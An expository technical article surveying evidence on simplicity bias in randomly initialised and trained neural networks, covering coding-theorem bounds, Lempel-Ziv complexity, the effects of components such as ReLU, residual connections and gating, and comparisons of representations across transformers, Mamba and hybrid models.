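# Evidence that simplicity bias and learned representations are shared across neural architectures

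## What an architecture is, and what it would mean for two of them to share a bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, nearly always by some form of gradient descent, so that the network's outputs come closer to a set of examples. The architecture is the part the designer fixes before training, which includes the layers, the connections between them and the non-linear functions they apply. Several quite different architectures are in wide use. Researchers keep reporting that training often produces simple functions when more complicated ones would fit the same data, and that trained networks of different designs often represent their inputs in similar ways. It is hard to determine how far either pattern holds across architectures, because architectures have parts in common and "the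 same bias" can mean at least four things.

### Five architectures and their parts

Three components appear in many architectures. A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Normalisation rescales activations (the numbers passing through the network) to a standard size. A gate multiplies one signal by another, usually a number between 0 and 1, so the network can let the first signal through or shut it off.

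The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the plainest design. It multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights, applies a non-linearity, and multiplies again:

y = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In an MLP, every input entry can affect every output entry, each through its own weights, and nothing in the design marks two entries as neighbours. Deeper MLPs repeat this step. The textbook MLP has none of the three parts above.

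A convolutional network slides one small set of weights, the kernel K, along its input:

yₜ = Σⱼ Kⱼxₜ₋ⱼ

For images, the sum runs over two dimensions. The same weights apply at every position, so an edge detector works wherever the edge is. Each layer combines information only from positions within the kernel's width, so distant positions can interact only after several layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of layers needed at roughly n/k for a sequence of length n and a kernel of width k, or log_k(n) if the kernels have gaps. Early convolutional networks had no residual connections, but the later ResNet family uses them throughout, together with normalisation.

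The transformer comes from that same 2017 paper. At each position it computes a query, a key and a value, compares the query with the keys at other positions, and takes a mix of their values, weighted by how well they match:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Any position can use information from any other in a single step, but the model has to keep the keys and values of every position it has processed. Each transformer layer combines attention with an MLP, which works on each position separately. Vaswani and colleagues wrapped each of these two parts in the same way, as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). The "x +" is the residual connection, and the sum that builds up through the layers is the residual stream. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) distinguishes variants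 of the transformer by the order of these pieces.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network: it reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a state c forward. In the notation of Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, lightly adapted, the state changes by

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ ūₜ

where ū is the processed input, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and the gates f ("forget") and i ("input") depend on the current input and the previous output. A third gate controls what leaves the state. The standard LSTM has no residual connections between layers. But set the forget gate to one and the equation becomes "old state plus something new", which is a residual connection running along time instead of depth. The parallel is not far-fetched: according to *Machine Learning* (2025), the transformer's residual connections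 stand in for the gated units that keep a recurrent network's training signal from fading away.

A state-space model also carries a state, but updates it linearly:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ,  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The earlier model S4 uses the same matrices at every step, so one can unroll its recurrence into a convolution with the kernel CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. This makes S4 both a recurrent and a convolutional network. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) makes B, C and the step size depend on the current input, so that the model can keep some tokens (words or pieces of words) and ignore others. As a result, the recurrence can no longer be written as a convolution. Mamba has no attention and no separate MLP, and its state stays the same size however long the text gets.

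It does have a residual stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, write the update of a Mamba layer as

r⁽ˡ⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + W(s ⊙ g)

with r the stream, s the output of the state-space part and g a gate. The names "transformer" and "Mamba" mostly tell us how a network moves information between positions. As Sieber and colleagues point out, that block usually sits inside a larger design with other blocks and skip connections, and the larger design can be much the same in both. So a property of the residual stream and a property of transformers are different things, and someone who has studied only transformers cannot tell which one they have found.

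| Architecture | Residual connections | Normalisation | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, textbook form | no | no | no |
| Convolutional network | in ResNets, not in earlier designs | in ResNets | rarely |
| Transformer | yes | yes | not in the original, common since |
| LSTM | not between layers; the state adds up over time | no | three gates |
| Mamba | yes | yes | yes |

### Why a network needs a bias at all

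Take functions that read three bits and output one bit. Suppose the training set has four examples: 000→0, 011→0, 100→1 and 111→1. One rule that fits all four is "copy the first bit". Another is parity, "output 1 if the number of ones is odd". The two rules disagree on every one of the four remaining inputs. In total, 16 functions fit the training set, since each of the four unseen inputs can map to 0 or 1. This number grows quickly with the number of bits. With seven bits there are 128 inputs, and a training set covering half of them leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, about 18 billion billion.

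The data do not determine which of these functions a learner picks. Its inductive bias does, and a simplicity bias is one that favours functions that are simple by some stated measure. Different measures can disagree about the same function. By sensitivity, the probability that flipping one random input bit changes the output, copying scores 1/3 and parity scores 1, the maximum. Yet parity has a very short description. A learner that avoids sensitive functions and a learner that favours short programs could therefore both be called "simplicity-biased" but treat parity differently.

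A bias is also different from a limit on what a network can represent. In *Continuity Laws for Sequential Models*, Yu, Lyu and Erichson (2026) separate what a large enough model can learn from what a given model tends to learn. They asked whether a model's outputs settle on one continuous curve as the input signal is sampled more finely. S4 and S6 (the core of Mamba) are both state-space models derived from continuous equations, but when the researchers scaled the inputs up by factors of up to 32, S4's relative error held steady while S6's rose rapidly. On data from simulated physical systems, finer sampling at test time worsened the performance of trained S6 models but not S4 models. These results concern a bias towards continuity rather than simplicity, but if two state-space models can differ this much, "state-space models prefer simple functions" may already be too coarse a claim.

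### Four things "shared" can mean

Two architectures might share a bias before any training. Drawing a network's weights at random many times and counting how often it computes each function gives a prior over functions, P(f). Random networks tend to compute simple functions, and the priors of two architectures can agree, for instance by both giving copying far more probability than parity. The two architectures might also learn patterns in the same order during training. They might end up with similar representations, placing the same inputs close together. Or they might contain the same circuits, with corresponding parts doing corresponding steps of a computation.

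One of these can hold without another, though people often conflate them. For example, a shared prior does not guarantee a shared order of learning. Suppose we change one layer of an MLP so that it multiplies its weights by a fixed 10 before using them, and we start those weights ten times smaller. At random weights, the two networks compute the same functions with the same probabilities. But under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, the effective weights of that layer now move a hundred times as fast, because the gradient is ten times larger and each update is then multiplied by 10. The two networks can therefore learn things in a different order.

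Similar representations do not guarantee similar computation either. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Usama and Chang, who compared models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. The models scored 0.875 just before they committed to an answer and 0.274 afterwards. Alignment was also higher on problems that all the models failed (0.897) than on problems they solved (0.830). A high alignment score is therefore poor evidence that two models can do the same things, let alone that they do them in the same way.

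Whether two architectures share a circuit depends on how closely the circuits have to match. Wang and colleagues compared a small transformer, Pythia-160M, with a Mamba of similar size trained on the same text. They split each model's activations into features, found the best match in Mamba for each Pythia feature, and got an average correlation of 0.74. Two Pythias trained from different random seeds reached 0.76, so by this measure Mamba matched Pythia almost as well as another Pythia did. Both models also had a circuit for induction, which continues a repeated pattern the way it went before. The circuits were the same in outline, but Mamba often wrote the information about a token into its state one position late, and the transformer did not. The circuit therefore counts as shared if the question is only whether the algorithm recurs, but not if the goal is to edit the model at a particular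 position.

Similar behavior in two models also doesn't show that their architectures share a bias. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Mamba-like model with no attention blocks to imitate the transformer Pythia-1B. It reached a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text; lower is better) of 14.01, against 13.86 for the original. Evidently a network without attention can come close to computing the same function, but this doesn't show whether it would have learned that function without a teacher. Simpler methods of copying a transformer into Mamba had failed to keep the original's performance.

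### Three classes of claim

A finding is architecture-agnostic if it holds in every design tested. One clear exception disqualifies it, and the evidence for it is limited by the range of designs tested. To show that a finding is architecture-agnostic, researchers have to apply the same measure to several families of architecture, keeping data and size as similar as they can. It also helps to compare two copies of one architecture trained from different random seeds, as Wang and colleagues did, because two different architectures can hardly be expected to agree more closely than two such copies.

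A component-dependent claim attributes a property to a part that several designs share, such as the residual connection. The natural test is to remove the part from a network that has it and add it to one that lacks it, then see whether the property disappears from the first and appears in the second. But deep networks without residual connections are hard to train, so a property may disappear simply because the network learned less. The comparison therefore needs networks that do the task about equally well.

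A claim is attention-specific if it needs attention. Comparing a transformer with a plain MLP or an LSTM is close to useless for showing this, because those designs also lack the transformer's residual connections and normalisation. Mamba is a much better contrast, although it also drops the separate MLP and adds a gate and a short convolution. The best comparison changes only the block that mixes positions. Chen and colleagues did something like this when they added one layer of global attention to a recurrent model with a state of 64 numbers. Its error on exact retrieval fell from 0.994 to 0.000. They caution that the budgets were not equal, because the attention layer brings a memory that grows with the text. The experiment therefore shows that retrieval needed more storage than 64 numbers, but not that only attention could have supplied it.

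The word "attention" is also ambiguous. Sieber and colleagues showed that attention can be rewritten as a recurrence, but that with softmax the state would have to be infinitely large. With a simpler function in place of softmax, a finite state is enough. "Linear attention" of this kind is therefore a recurrence, and findings about it may not apply to the attention in an ordinary transformer.

### The models in use are already mixtures

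This matters because not every important language model in 2026 is a plain transformer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and its model card lists 69 layers of "Kimi Delta Attention" and 24 of full attention. Despite the name, Kimi Delta Attention is a linear recurrence. Another model uses three such layers for each layer of full attention, and its report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), describes how they work. For each new token, the layer looks up the value stored under the token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes the difference into a state of fixed size. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, found that K3's November successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 recurrent layers but limits each query in the other 24 to reading at most 2,048 selected positions.

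The residual stream is changing too. A standard residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight. Kimi's announcement of K3 names "Attention Residuals" as one of its two main architectural changes, and these, as *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) sets out, replace the plain sum with a weighted one:

ĥ_l = Σᵢ α_{i→l} sᵢ

Here the sᵢ come from earlier layers, and the weights α depend on what those layers produced. Raschka notes that DeepSeek V4 widens the residual path instead. A result that relies on plain addition in the residual stream may not hold under either change, so it needs to be checked in each case.

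Most work on the internals of language models has studied plain transformers, and arguments about whether future systems might scheme rely partly on evidence from these networks. Hybrids, which combine recurrent and attention layers, can split a task between the two types in ways that a pure design cannot. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers in the hybrids it examined help build the query and the softmax attention layers do the lookup, whether the recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2. Better models for such studies became available only recently, on 30 November 2026, when the research institute Ai2 released five small hybrids with 80% recurrent layers and 20% full attention, along with 1,707 snapshots from their training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a successor to Pythia, the suite of plain transformers used in much of the earlier work.

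## Why networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions

Any setting of a network's weights makes it compute some function, whether or not anyone has trained it. The parameter-function map is the rule that takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the function f that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function, and some functions take up far more of the space of weights than others. The prior over functions measures how much each one takes up:

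P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the distribution we draw the weights from, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. So P(f) is the probability of getting f from random weights. Because p(θ) is part of the definition, the prior depends on both the architecture and how we draw its weights.

### The seven-bit case

Most of the evidence comes from functions that take seven bits as input and output one. Listing such a function's outputs for all 128 inputs in order, from 0000000 to 1111111, gives a string of 128 bits. Each possible string corresponds to a different function, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and you would not expect to see the same function twice in a hundred million random networks.

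That is not what happens. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights up to 10¹⁰ times for an MLP with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. The same functions kept coming up. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the one at rank r had a probability close to

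P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r)

This is Zipf's law, here with no adjustable constant. It predicts that the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, more than 10³⁶ times its probability under a uniform prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that P(f) ranges over about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10¹⁰ can show only the top ten orders, so the rest are extrapolated from the curve. Changing the distribution of the weights from Gaussian to uniform, or from narrow to wide, made very little difference.

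The common functions were also simple. To make that precise, we need a measure of simplicity.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its stand-in

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A long string of zeros has a short program, but a typical string of coin flips has none much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. The same counting implies that the number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ.

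The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits that doesn't depend on x (the "invariance theorem"). But no program can compute K(x) for every x, because confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing which shorter programs ever finish running. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves in general.

Researchers therefore use estimates. The usual one in this work is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression method. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything that came before. Repetitive strings need few words. For a string of length n that needs N words,

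K_LZ(x) = log₂(n) × ½[N(x) + N(x reversed)]

except that strings of only zeros or only ones score log₂(n). For our 128-bit strings log₂(n) is 7, so a constant function scores 7. Copying the first bit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. That takes three words in either direction, for a score of 21. Parity takes 13 words and scores 91. For comparison, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, saw no score above 179 in a hundred million random strings. Lempel-Ziv complexity thus puts parity about halfway up the scale, even though a very short program computes it. A method that only looks for repeated stretches mostly misses a rule like that.

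### The coding-theorem bound

Why should simple functions be common? The argument starts with computers rather than networks. Suppose we feed a computer random bits as its program. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, and we hit on exactly those bits with probability 2^(−K(x)), so x comes up at least that often. Levin proved in 1974 that it doesn't come up much more often either:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

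where c does not depend on x. This "coding theorem" holds for universal computers, which can run any program, and a neural network is not one. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for ordinary maps. In our case the input to the map is a setting of the weights, and the output x is a function. The derivation goes like this:

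1. Run the map on every possible input and list the outputs with their probabilities. Given the map and the number of inputs, a program of fixed length can do this.
2. Use the list to give each output a code word, with shorter words for more probable outputs. A standard code needs about −log₂ P(x) bits for output x.
3. The map, the number of inputs and the code word are now enough to print x. So, given the first two, the shortest program for x has at most −log₂ P(x) bits plus a constant. Turned round, this says P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | map) + constant), where K(x | map) is the complexity of x for someone who already has the map.
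4. If the map is much simpler than x, having it saves almost nothing, so K(x | map) is close to K(x).
5. Replace K(x) by an estimate such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and let two constants, a and b, absorb the errors.

For a network, the result is

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Steps 1 to 3 are a proof. Step 4 is safe only when x is complex enough, and only experiments can justify step 5.

The map must also be simple, as step 4 requires, and non-linear, with many possible outputs and many more inputs than outputs. It must not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compressor can't shorten much. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet these conditions. The program that reads in a list of weights, puts them in their layers and evaluates the network is short, whereas a typical function of n bits takes 2ⁿ bits to write down. This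 reasoning doesn't depend on the type of layer, so it should also apply to transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, which have short code too.

Dingle and colleagues estimate the bound's constant a by dividing log₂ of the number of outputs by the largest complexity, and they set b to zero unless the data support another value. For seven-bit functions, a ≈ 128/179 ≈ 0.7. This makes the bound about 0.03 for a constant function, 3 × 10⁻⁵ for copying the first bit and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for parity.

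### What the bound does not prove

The bound is only an upper limit, so it prevents complex functions from being common without making simple functions common. A network that computed all 2¹²⁸ functions equally often would satisfy it, because each function would have probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and the bound falls to about that level only at the highest complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues write that these arguments "do not prove that maps are biased". However, if a suitable map is biased, its bias should follow the bound.

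A map that fails the conditions can have a strong bias of some other kind. Dingle and colleagues took a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s, multiplied it by binary vectors, and turned each entry of the result into 0 or 1 according to its sign. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The matrix contains about a thousand random choices, so the map is not simple and step 4 fails. When they instead built the matrix by repeatedly shifting a single simple row by one place, the outputs were biased towards simplicity. The random matrix result is not a counterexample for P(f), even though the matrix resembles a network layer, because in P(f) the weights are the input to the map, and the map is just the short program that uses them.

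Some simple functions are also rare in random networks, so low Lempel-Ziv complexity doesn't guarantee that a function will be common. Mingard and colleagues drew 10⁸ random networks that compute five-bit functions and never got the string 1001 repeated eight times. This string has low Lempel-Ziv complexity and represents a function that checks whether the last two bits are equal. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) showed that outputs with probabilities far below the ceiling come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs together can have only a limited share of the probability.

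*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that networks with random weights are biased in the simplest case, the perceptron. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. If it has n binary inputs and no constant term, and positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number of input combinations on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

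The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. Suppose a unit has two binary inputs, with weights of sizes 1 and 2. If both weights are positive, the unit outputs 1 on three of the four input combinations. It outputs 1 on two combinations if only the larger weight is positive, on one if only the smaller weight is positive, and on none if neither is. For any number of inputs, each choice of signs gives a different count, and all choices of signs are equally likely, so the counts are equally likely too.

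With seven inputs, each count therefore has a probability of 1/128. Only one function outputs 0 everywhere, so it gets the whole 1/128. The perceptron can compute seven functions that output 1 on exactly one input, and these get 1/896 each on average. Many more functions share the 1/128 for each count near the middle. This produces a bias towards "low entropy" functions, whose outputs are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1, and such functions tend to be simple. Low entropy doesn't fully explain the bias towards simple functions, however. Among the perceptron's functions with exactly 64 ones, the seven most common were those that copy a single input bit.

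Mingard and colleagues also proved that in very wide ReLU networks, which use the max(0, ·) non-linearity, extra layers generally strengthen the bias towards low entropy. They found one exception to the bias, a perceptron without a constant term whose input values are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. It gives opposite outputs to opposite inputs, so it always outputs 1 on exactly half the inputs. The bias appears when a few layers are added.

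### Weakening the bias on purpose

None of this shows that the bias is why networks generalise, or get new inputs right after training. Earlier researchers could not change the bias by much, so some other property of networks might have been responsible for generalisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to change the bias by drawing the weights from a Gaussian distribution and varying its standard deviation σ from 1 to 8. They used MLPs with ten layers of 40 units and the tanh non-linearity, an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1, and estimated the prior from 10⁸ draws.

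At σ = 1 the prior was almost the same as that of a ReLU network. At σ = 8, complex functions came up much more often. The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got every training example right, and tested them on the other 64. 2⁶⁴ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random gets about half of the test inputs wrong. On simple targets the σ = 1 networks did far better than this, and clearly better than the σ = 8 networks. On very complex targets both did badly. Across 1,000 training runs per target, the σ = 1 networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically learned a more complex one.

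What makes this result interesting is that the σ = 8 networks still have a huge bias towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that their simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That isn't enough, because complex functions are so numerous. Let P(K) be the probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K. There are about 2ᴷ such functions, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), we get

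P(K) ∝ 2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α is 1, the two factors cancel and P(K) is flat, so a random network is as likely to compute a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 30. They found roughly this at σ = 1. If α is 0.8, a complexity of 120 is about 260,000 times as likely as 30. A uniform prior has α = 0.

A flat P(K) prevents overfitting because the training data then eliminate complex functions much faster than simple ones. Suppose that the target has a complexity of 20 bits. All levels of complexity start with similar probability, and the target has about 2⁻²⁰ of its level. A typical complex function has nothing to do with the target, so it matches 64 training labels with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. After training, the target is about 2⁴⁴ times as probable as all the surviving functions at one high level of complexity put together. With a uniform prior, the target starts at 2⁻¹²⁸, and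 the unrelated functions that happen to fit have a total of about 2⁻⁶⁴. They win by a factor of 2⁶⁴. (The calculation ignores functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs, and it assumes that training picks among the functions that fit roughly in proportion to P(f), which is a separate claim.)

Mingard and colleagues tested this explanation by training on 100 inputs and discarding every function above a complexity cap. As they raised the cap past the complexity of the target, a learner that chose at random among the remaining functions got steadily worse. The performance of the σ = 1 networks hardly changed, because they rarely arrived at complex functions. The trend with σ also held on real images. MLPs trained on small subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) made more errors with larger σ and more layers.

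Large weights weaken the bias in tanh networks because each layer magnifies small differences between its inputs, while tanh squeezes the results back into the range from −1 to 1. After enough layers, even two inputs that differ in a single bit produce unrelated outputs. This is called the chaotic regime. In a 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues work out the extreme case, where the layers are infinitely wide and both the depth and σ go to infinity. The outputs for any two inputs are then uncorrelated, so each label is in effect an independent coin flip. This makes all functions equally likely, which removes the bias. ReLU networks do not become chaotic in the same way, and their bias barely changes with σ.

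The σ = 1 and σ = 8 networks have the same architecture, and the coding-theorem bound applies to both, but one overfits simple targets much more than the other. Architecture alone therefore does not determine the strength of the simplicity bias, and the result of comparing two architectures can depend on how their weights are drawn.

### Objections and replies

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Communications* published for the 2025 paper, one referee called a ten-layer network on seven bits "extremely unrealistic" and did not change their mind after the replies. Mingard and colleagues compared their set-up to the Ising model, a grid of up-or-down arrows that physicists use to understand magnets, although real magnets are far more complicated. The puzzle is why networks don't overfit, and even this small network has ample opportunity to, with 2⁶⁴ functions to choose from. They also reported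 similar results for very wide networks and added a test with 128 input bits, in which an ordinary network learned simple functions but not complex ones, and a network with slightly larger σ learned neither. These results answer the objection well for generalisation, but nobody can measure P(f) by counting when there are 2^(2¹²⁸) functions, so the direct evidence about the prior still comes from tiny inputs.

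Another referee asked what was left to explain, since infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, an older and better understood type of learner, and theorists can already calculate how well those generalise. Mingard and colleagues replied that these calculations give the error once we know how well a kernel matches the task, but don't explain why it matches. The referee accepted this and recommended publication. The referee had also pointed out that all the experiments used σ of 1 or more. New runs with smaller weights showed that P(K) stays approximately flat below 1, and that for ten layers it only starts to bend noticeably at about 1.5.

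The choice of complexity measure is a harder problem. A function's Lempel-Ziv score depends on the order in which we list the inputs, which is not a property of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues report similar results with several other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula they could find for the function and two measures related to sensitivity. The contrast between σ = 1 and σ = 8 also holds when the measure is changed. But Mingard and colleagues knew of no such comparison for image datasets. K(x) also depends on the programming language, by up to a fixed number of bits. That number is negligible for very long strings but may not be for strings of 128 bits. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, whom Mingard and colleagues cite, argues that a suitable choice of machine can make any given string as simple as we like. It is therefore safer to say that random networks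 favour functions that are simple by several named measures than that they favour simplicity in general.

The bias is also not always useful. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner beats guessing, so a network that does better than guessing on simple targets must do worse on others. For example, when Mingard and colleagues trained σ = 1 networks on parity with 16 of the 32 five-bit inputs, the networks did worse than guessing on the other 16. They did learn parity when trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs.

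### The architectures behind this evidence

Almost all of these experiments used fully connected networks (perceptrons and MLPs) with ReLU or tanh activations and zero to ten hidden layers. The main exception is a four-layer convolutional network that Valle Pérez and colleagues tested on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label that many images with 0 or 1, too many to estimate each labelling's probability by counting how often it occurs. The researchers instead approximated the probabilities using the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Across 250 random networks, the more probable labellings were also simpler, as measured by the critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. This supports the same conclusion as the MLP experiments, but the probabilities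 are approximations and the sample is small. Mingard and colleagues also reported some evidence of a bias towards low entropy in convolutional networks on image data.

None of these papers estimated the prior of a transformer, an LSTM or a state-space model by drawing random weights. The coding-theorem argument gives a reason to expect that any bias in these models also favours simple functions, but much less reason to expect a bias of the same strength. This is because, as Mingard and colleagues noted in 2019, the bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, and may not capture differences due to architectural details.

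## Which components produce the bias towards simplicity

The evidence from random MLPs doesn't show whether all neural networks have a simplicity bias or only those with certain components. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that the bias comes from the components. On this account, every architecture prefers functions of some typical level of complexity, which need not be low and can be observed before training. ReLU activations, residual connections and layer normalisation keep this level low. Many real tasks have fairly simple targets, so networks with these components tend to generalise well.

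### Scoring random networks

Teney and colleagues mostly used networks with two inputs and one output, because you can plot their output as a greyscale picture. They chose the weights at random from a range common at the start of training, evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid of inputs, and scored the resulting picture in three ways.

The main score treats the picture as a sum of waves. If |f̃(k)| is the strength of the wave with frequency k, then

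C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|

This is the average frequency, weighted by strength. A picture with nine tenths of its strength at frequency 1 and one tenth at frequency 20 scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. A second score uses polynomials instead of waves and the polynomial's order instead of the frequency. For the third, the researchers rounded the outputs to ten levels, arranged them in a sequence, and counted the entries in the dictionary that Lempel-Ziv compression builds for it. The three scores agreed closely across random networks, and drawing the weights from other distributions gave similar results.

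These scores measure how complex a typical random function is. They don't estimate P(f), so they can't be used to calculate how much more likely copying is than parity. But they work for continuous functions and for many kinds of network, where counting how often each function comes up is infeasible.

### The components one by one

The table summarises what Teney and colleagues found when they varied the parts of an MLP, and adds where each part usually occurs.

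| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | lower | most MLPs, convolutional networks and transformers; Mamba |
| Residual connections | lower | ResNets, transformers, Mamba |
| Layer normalisation | removes the effect of large weights | transformers; a variant in Mamba |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian activations | higher, especially in deep networks or with large weights | tanh in LSTMs |
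| Depth | higher, but not with ReLU or residual connections | any network |
| Large weights | higher, but not with ReLU or layer normalisation | any network |
| Multiplicative gating | higher | LSTMs, Mamba, many recent transformers |
| Width | none | any network |

ReLU's output scales in proportion to its input, since max(0, cx) = c · max(0, x) for any positive c. If we double every weight in a ReLU network and adjust the constant terms to match, the network's output is multiplied by a constant but keeps its shape. Nearly all the random ReLU networks had low complexity, whatever their depth and weight size. GELU and Swish, which are smooth functions similar to ReLU, lack this exact scaling property, and the complexity of networks that use them rises slightly with depth and larger weights.

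With other activations, scale changes the function's shape. The function sin(10x) oscillates ten times as often as sin(x), and tanh(10x) is close to a step function. Stacking layers compounds this effect, as in the tanh networks that overfitted at σ = 8.

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to have mean zero and standard deviation one, so doubling the weights leaves them unchanged. This stops functions from getting more complex as weights grow, though it doesn't exactly make them simpler. Layer normalisation usually includes a learned scaling factor, a single number that training can adjust to change how complex the functions are that the network is biased towards.

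Teney and colleagues found that residual connections kept complexity near the bottom of the range at every depth and for every activation they tried. In a plain network, each new layer passes the whole signal through another non-linearity, but a residual connection, x + φ(x), also lets the signal bypass it.

Gating works in the opposite direction, and a textbook identity shows why:

sin(ax) · sin(bx) = ½ cos((a − b)x) − ½ cos((a + b)x)

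Multiplying waves of frequency 3 and 5 produces waves of frequency 2 and 8. Gated layers multiply signals, so each one can create frequencies that none of its inputs had. In gated networks, complexity rose with depth and weight size even when the activation was ReLU.

Width does not affect the bias towards simplicity because the extra units' random weights come from the same distribution, and their contributions average out. A wider network can represent more functions after training, but with random weights it typically computes a function as simple as a narrower network's.

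### Why depth affects ReLU and tanh so differently

These results come from simulations, but Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, derive much of the interaction between activation and depth for infinitely wide random MLPs. Let κ be the function that turns the correlation between two inputs into the correlation between their activations one layer later. A deep network applies κ again and again. If two inputs are nearly identical, with correlation 1 − ε, then after L layers the correlation is roughly

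1 − κ′(1)ᴸ ε

so everything depends on whether the slope κ′(1) is below, at or above 1. Below 1, depth erases the difference between neighbouring inputs and the function becomes constant. Above 1, the network is in the chaotic regime. For ReLU, κ′(u) = 1 − arccos(u)/π, which is exactly 1 at u = 1. For tanh the slope is above 1.

Di Lillo and colleagues simulated networks on a sphere and measured how many frequencies accounted for 99% of the variance. With one hidden layer, ReLU and tanh hardly differed, as ReLU needed frequencies up to 2 and tanh up to 3. With 80 layers, ReLU needed only frequency 1, whereas tanh needed more than 1,537. The ReLU functions are not perfectly smooth, however, because they develop narrow spikes that contribute little variance but become sharper with depth.

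The theory also shows that "other activations" is too broad a category, because whether an activation function favours simplicity often depends on the scale of its input. A Gaussian activation has a slope of 1/3 at its standard scale, so deep random networks built with it are almost constant. Multiplying its input by about 1.55 raises the slope to 1, and any larger factor makes the networks chaotic. For the cosine, the switch comes at a factor of about 1.1. *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks* (2026) builds on the same three cases, in which the slope is below, at or above 1.

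### A network that prefers no frequency

Simplicity bias is not a property of all neural networks, since Teney and colleagues built one without it. Their network has a single hidden layer of sine units with fixed input weights, one unit for each frequency. Training can change only the strength and the phase (the sideways shift) of each wave. Random weights therefore make every frequency equally strong, and the resulting pictures look like white noise.

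Gradient descent trains this network easily, but the trained network does not generalise. After training on 40% of the pixels of a photograph, it reproduced those pixels perfectly but gave what looked like random values for the rest. Nothing in the design favours one way of filling the gaps over another.

This doesn't contradict the coding-theorem bound, which assumes a map with many more inputs than outputs. In this network, the weights are little more than another way of writing down the function, so simple functions get no extra share of weight space. The network lacks a preference only by the frequency measure, but that is enough to refute the claim that all neural networks favour low frequencies. It also puts simplicity bias in the component-dependent class of claims.

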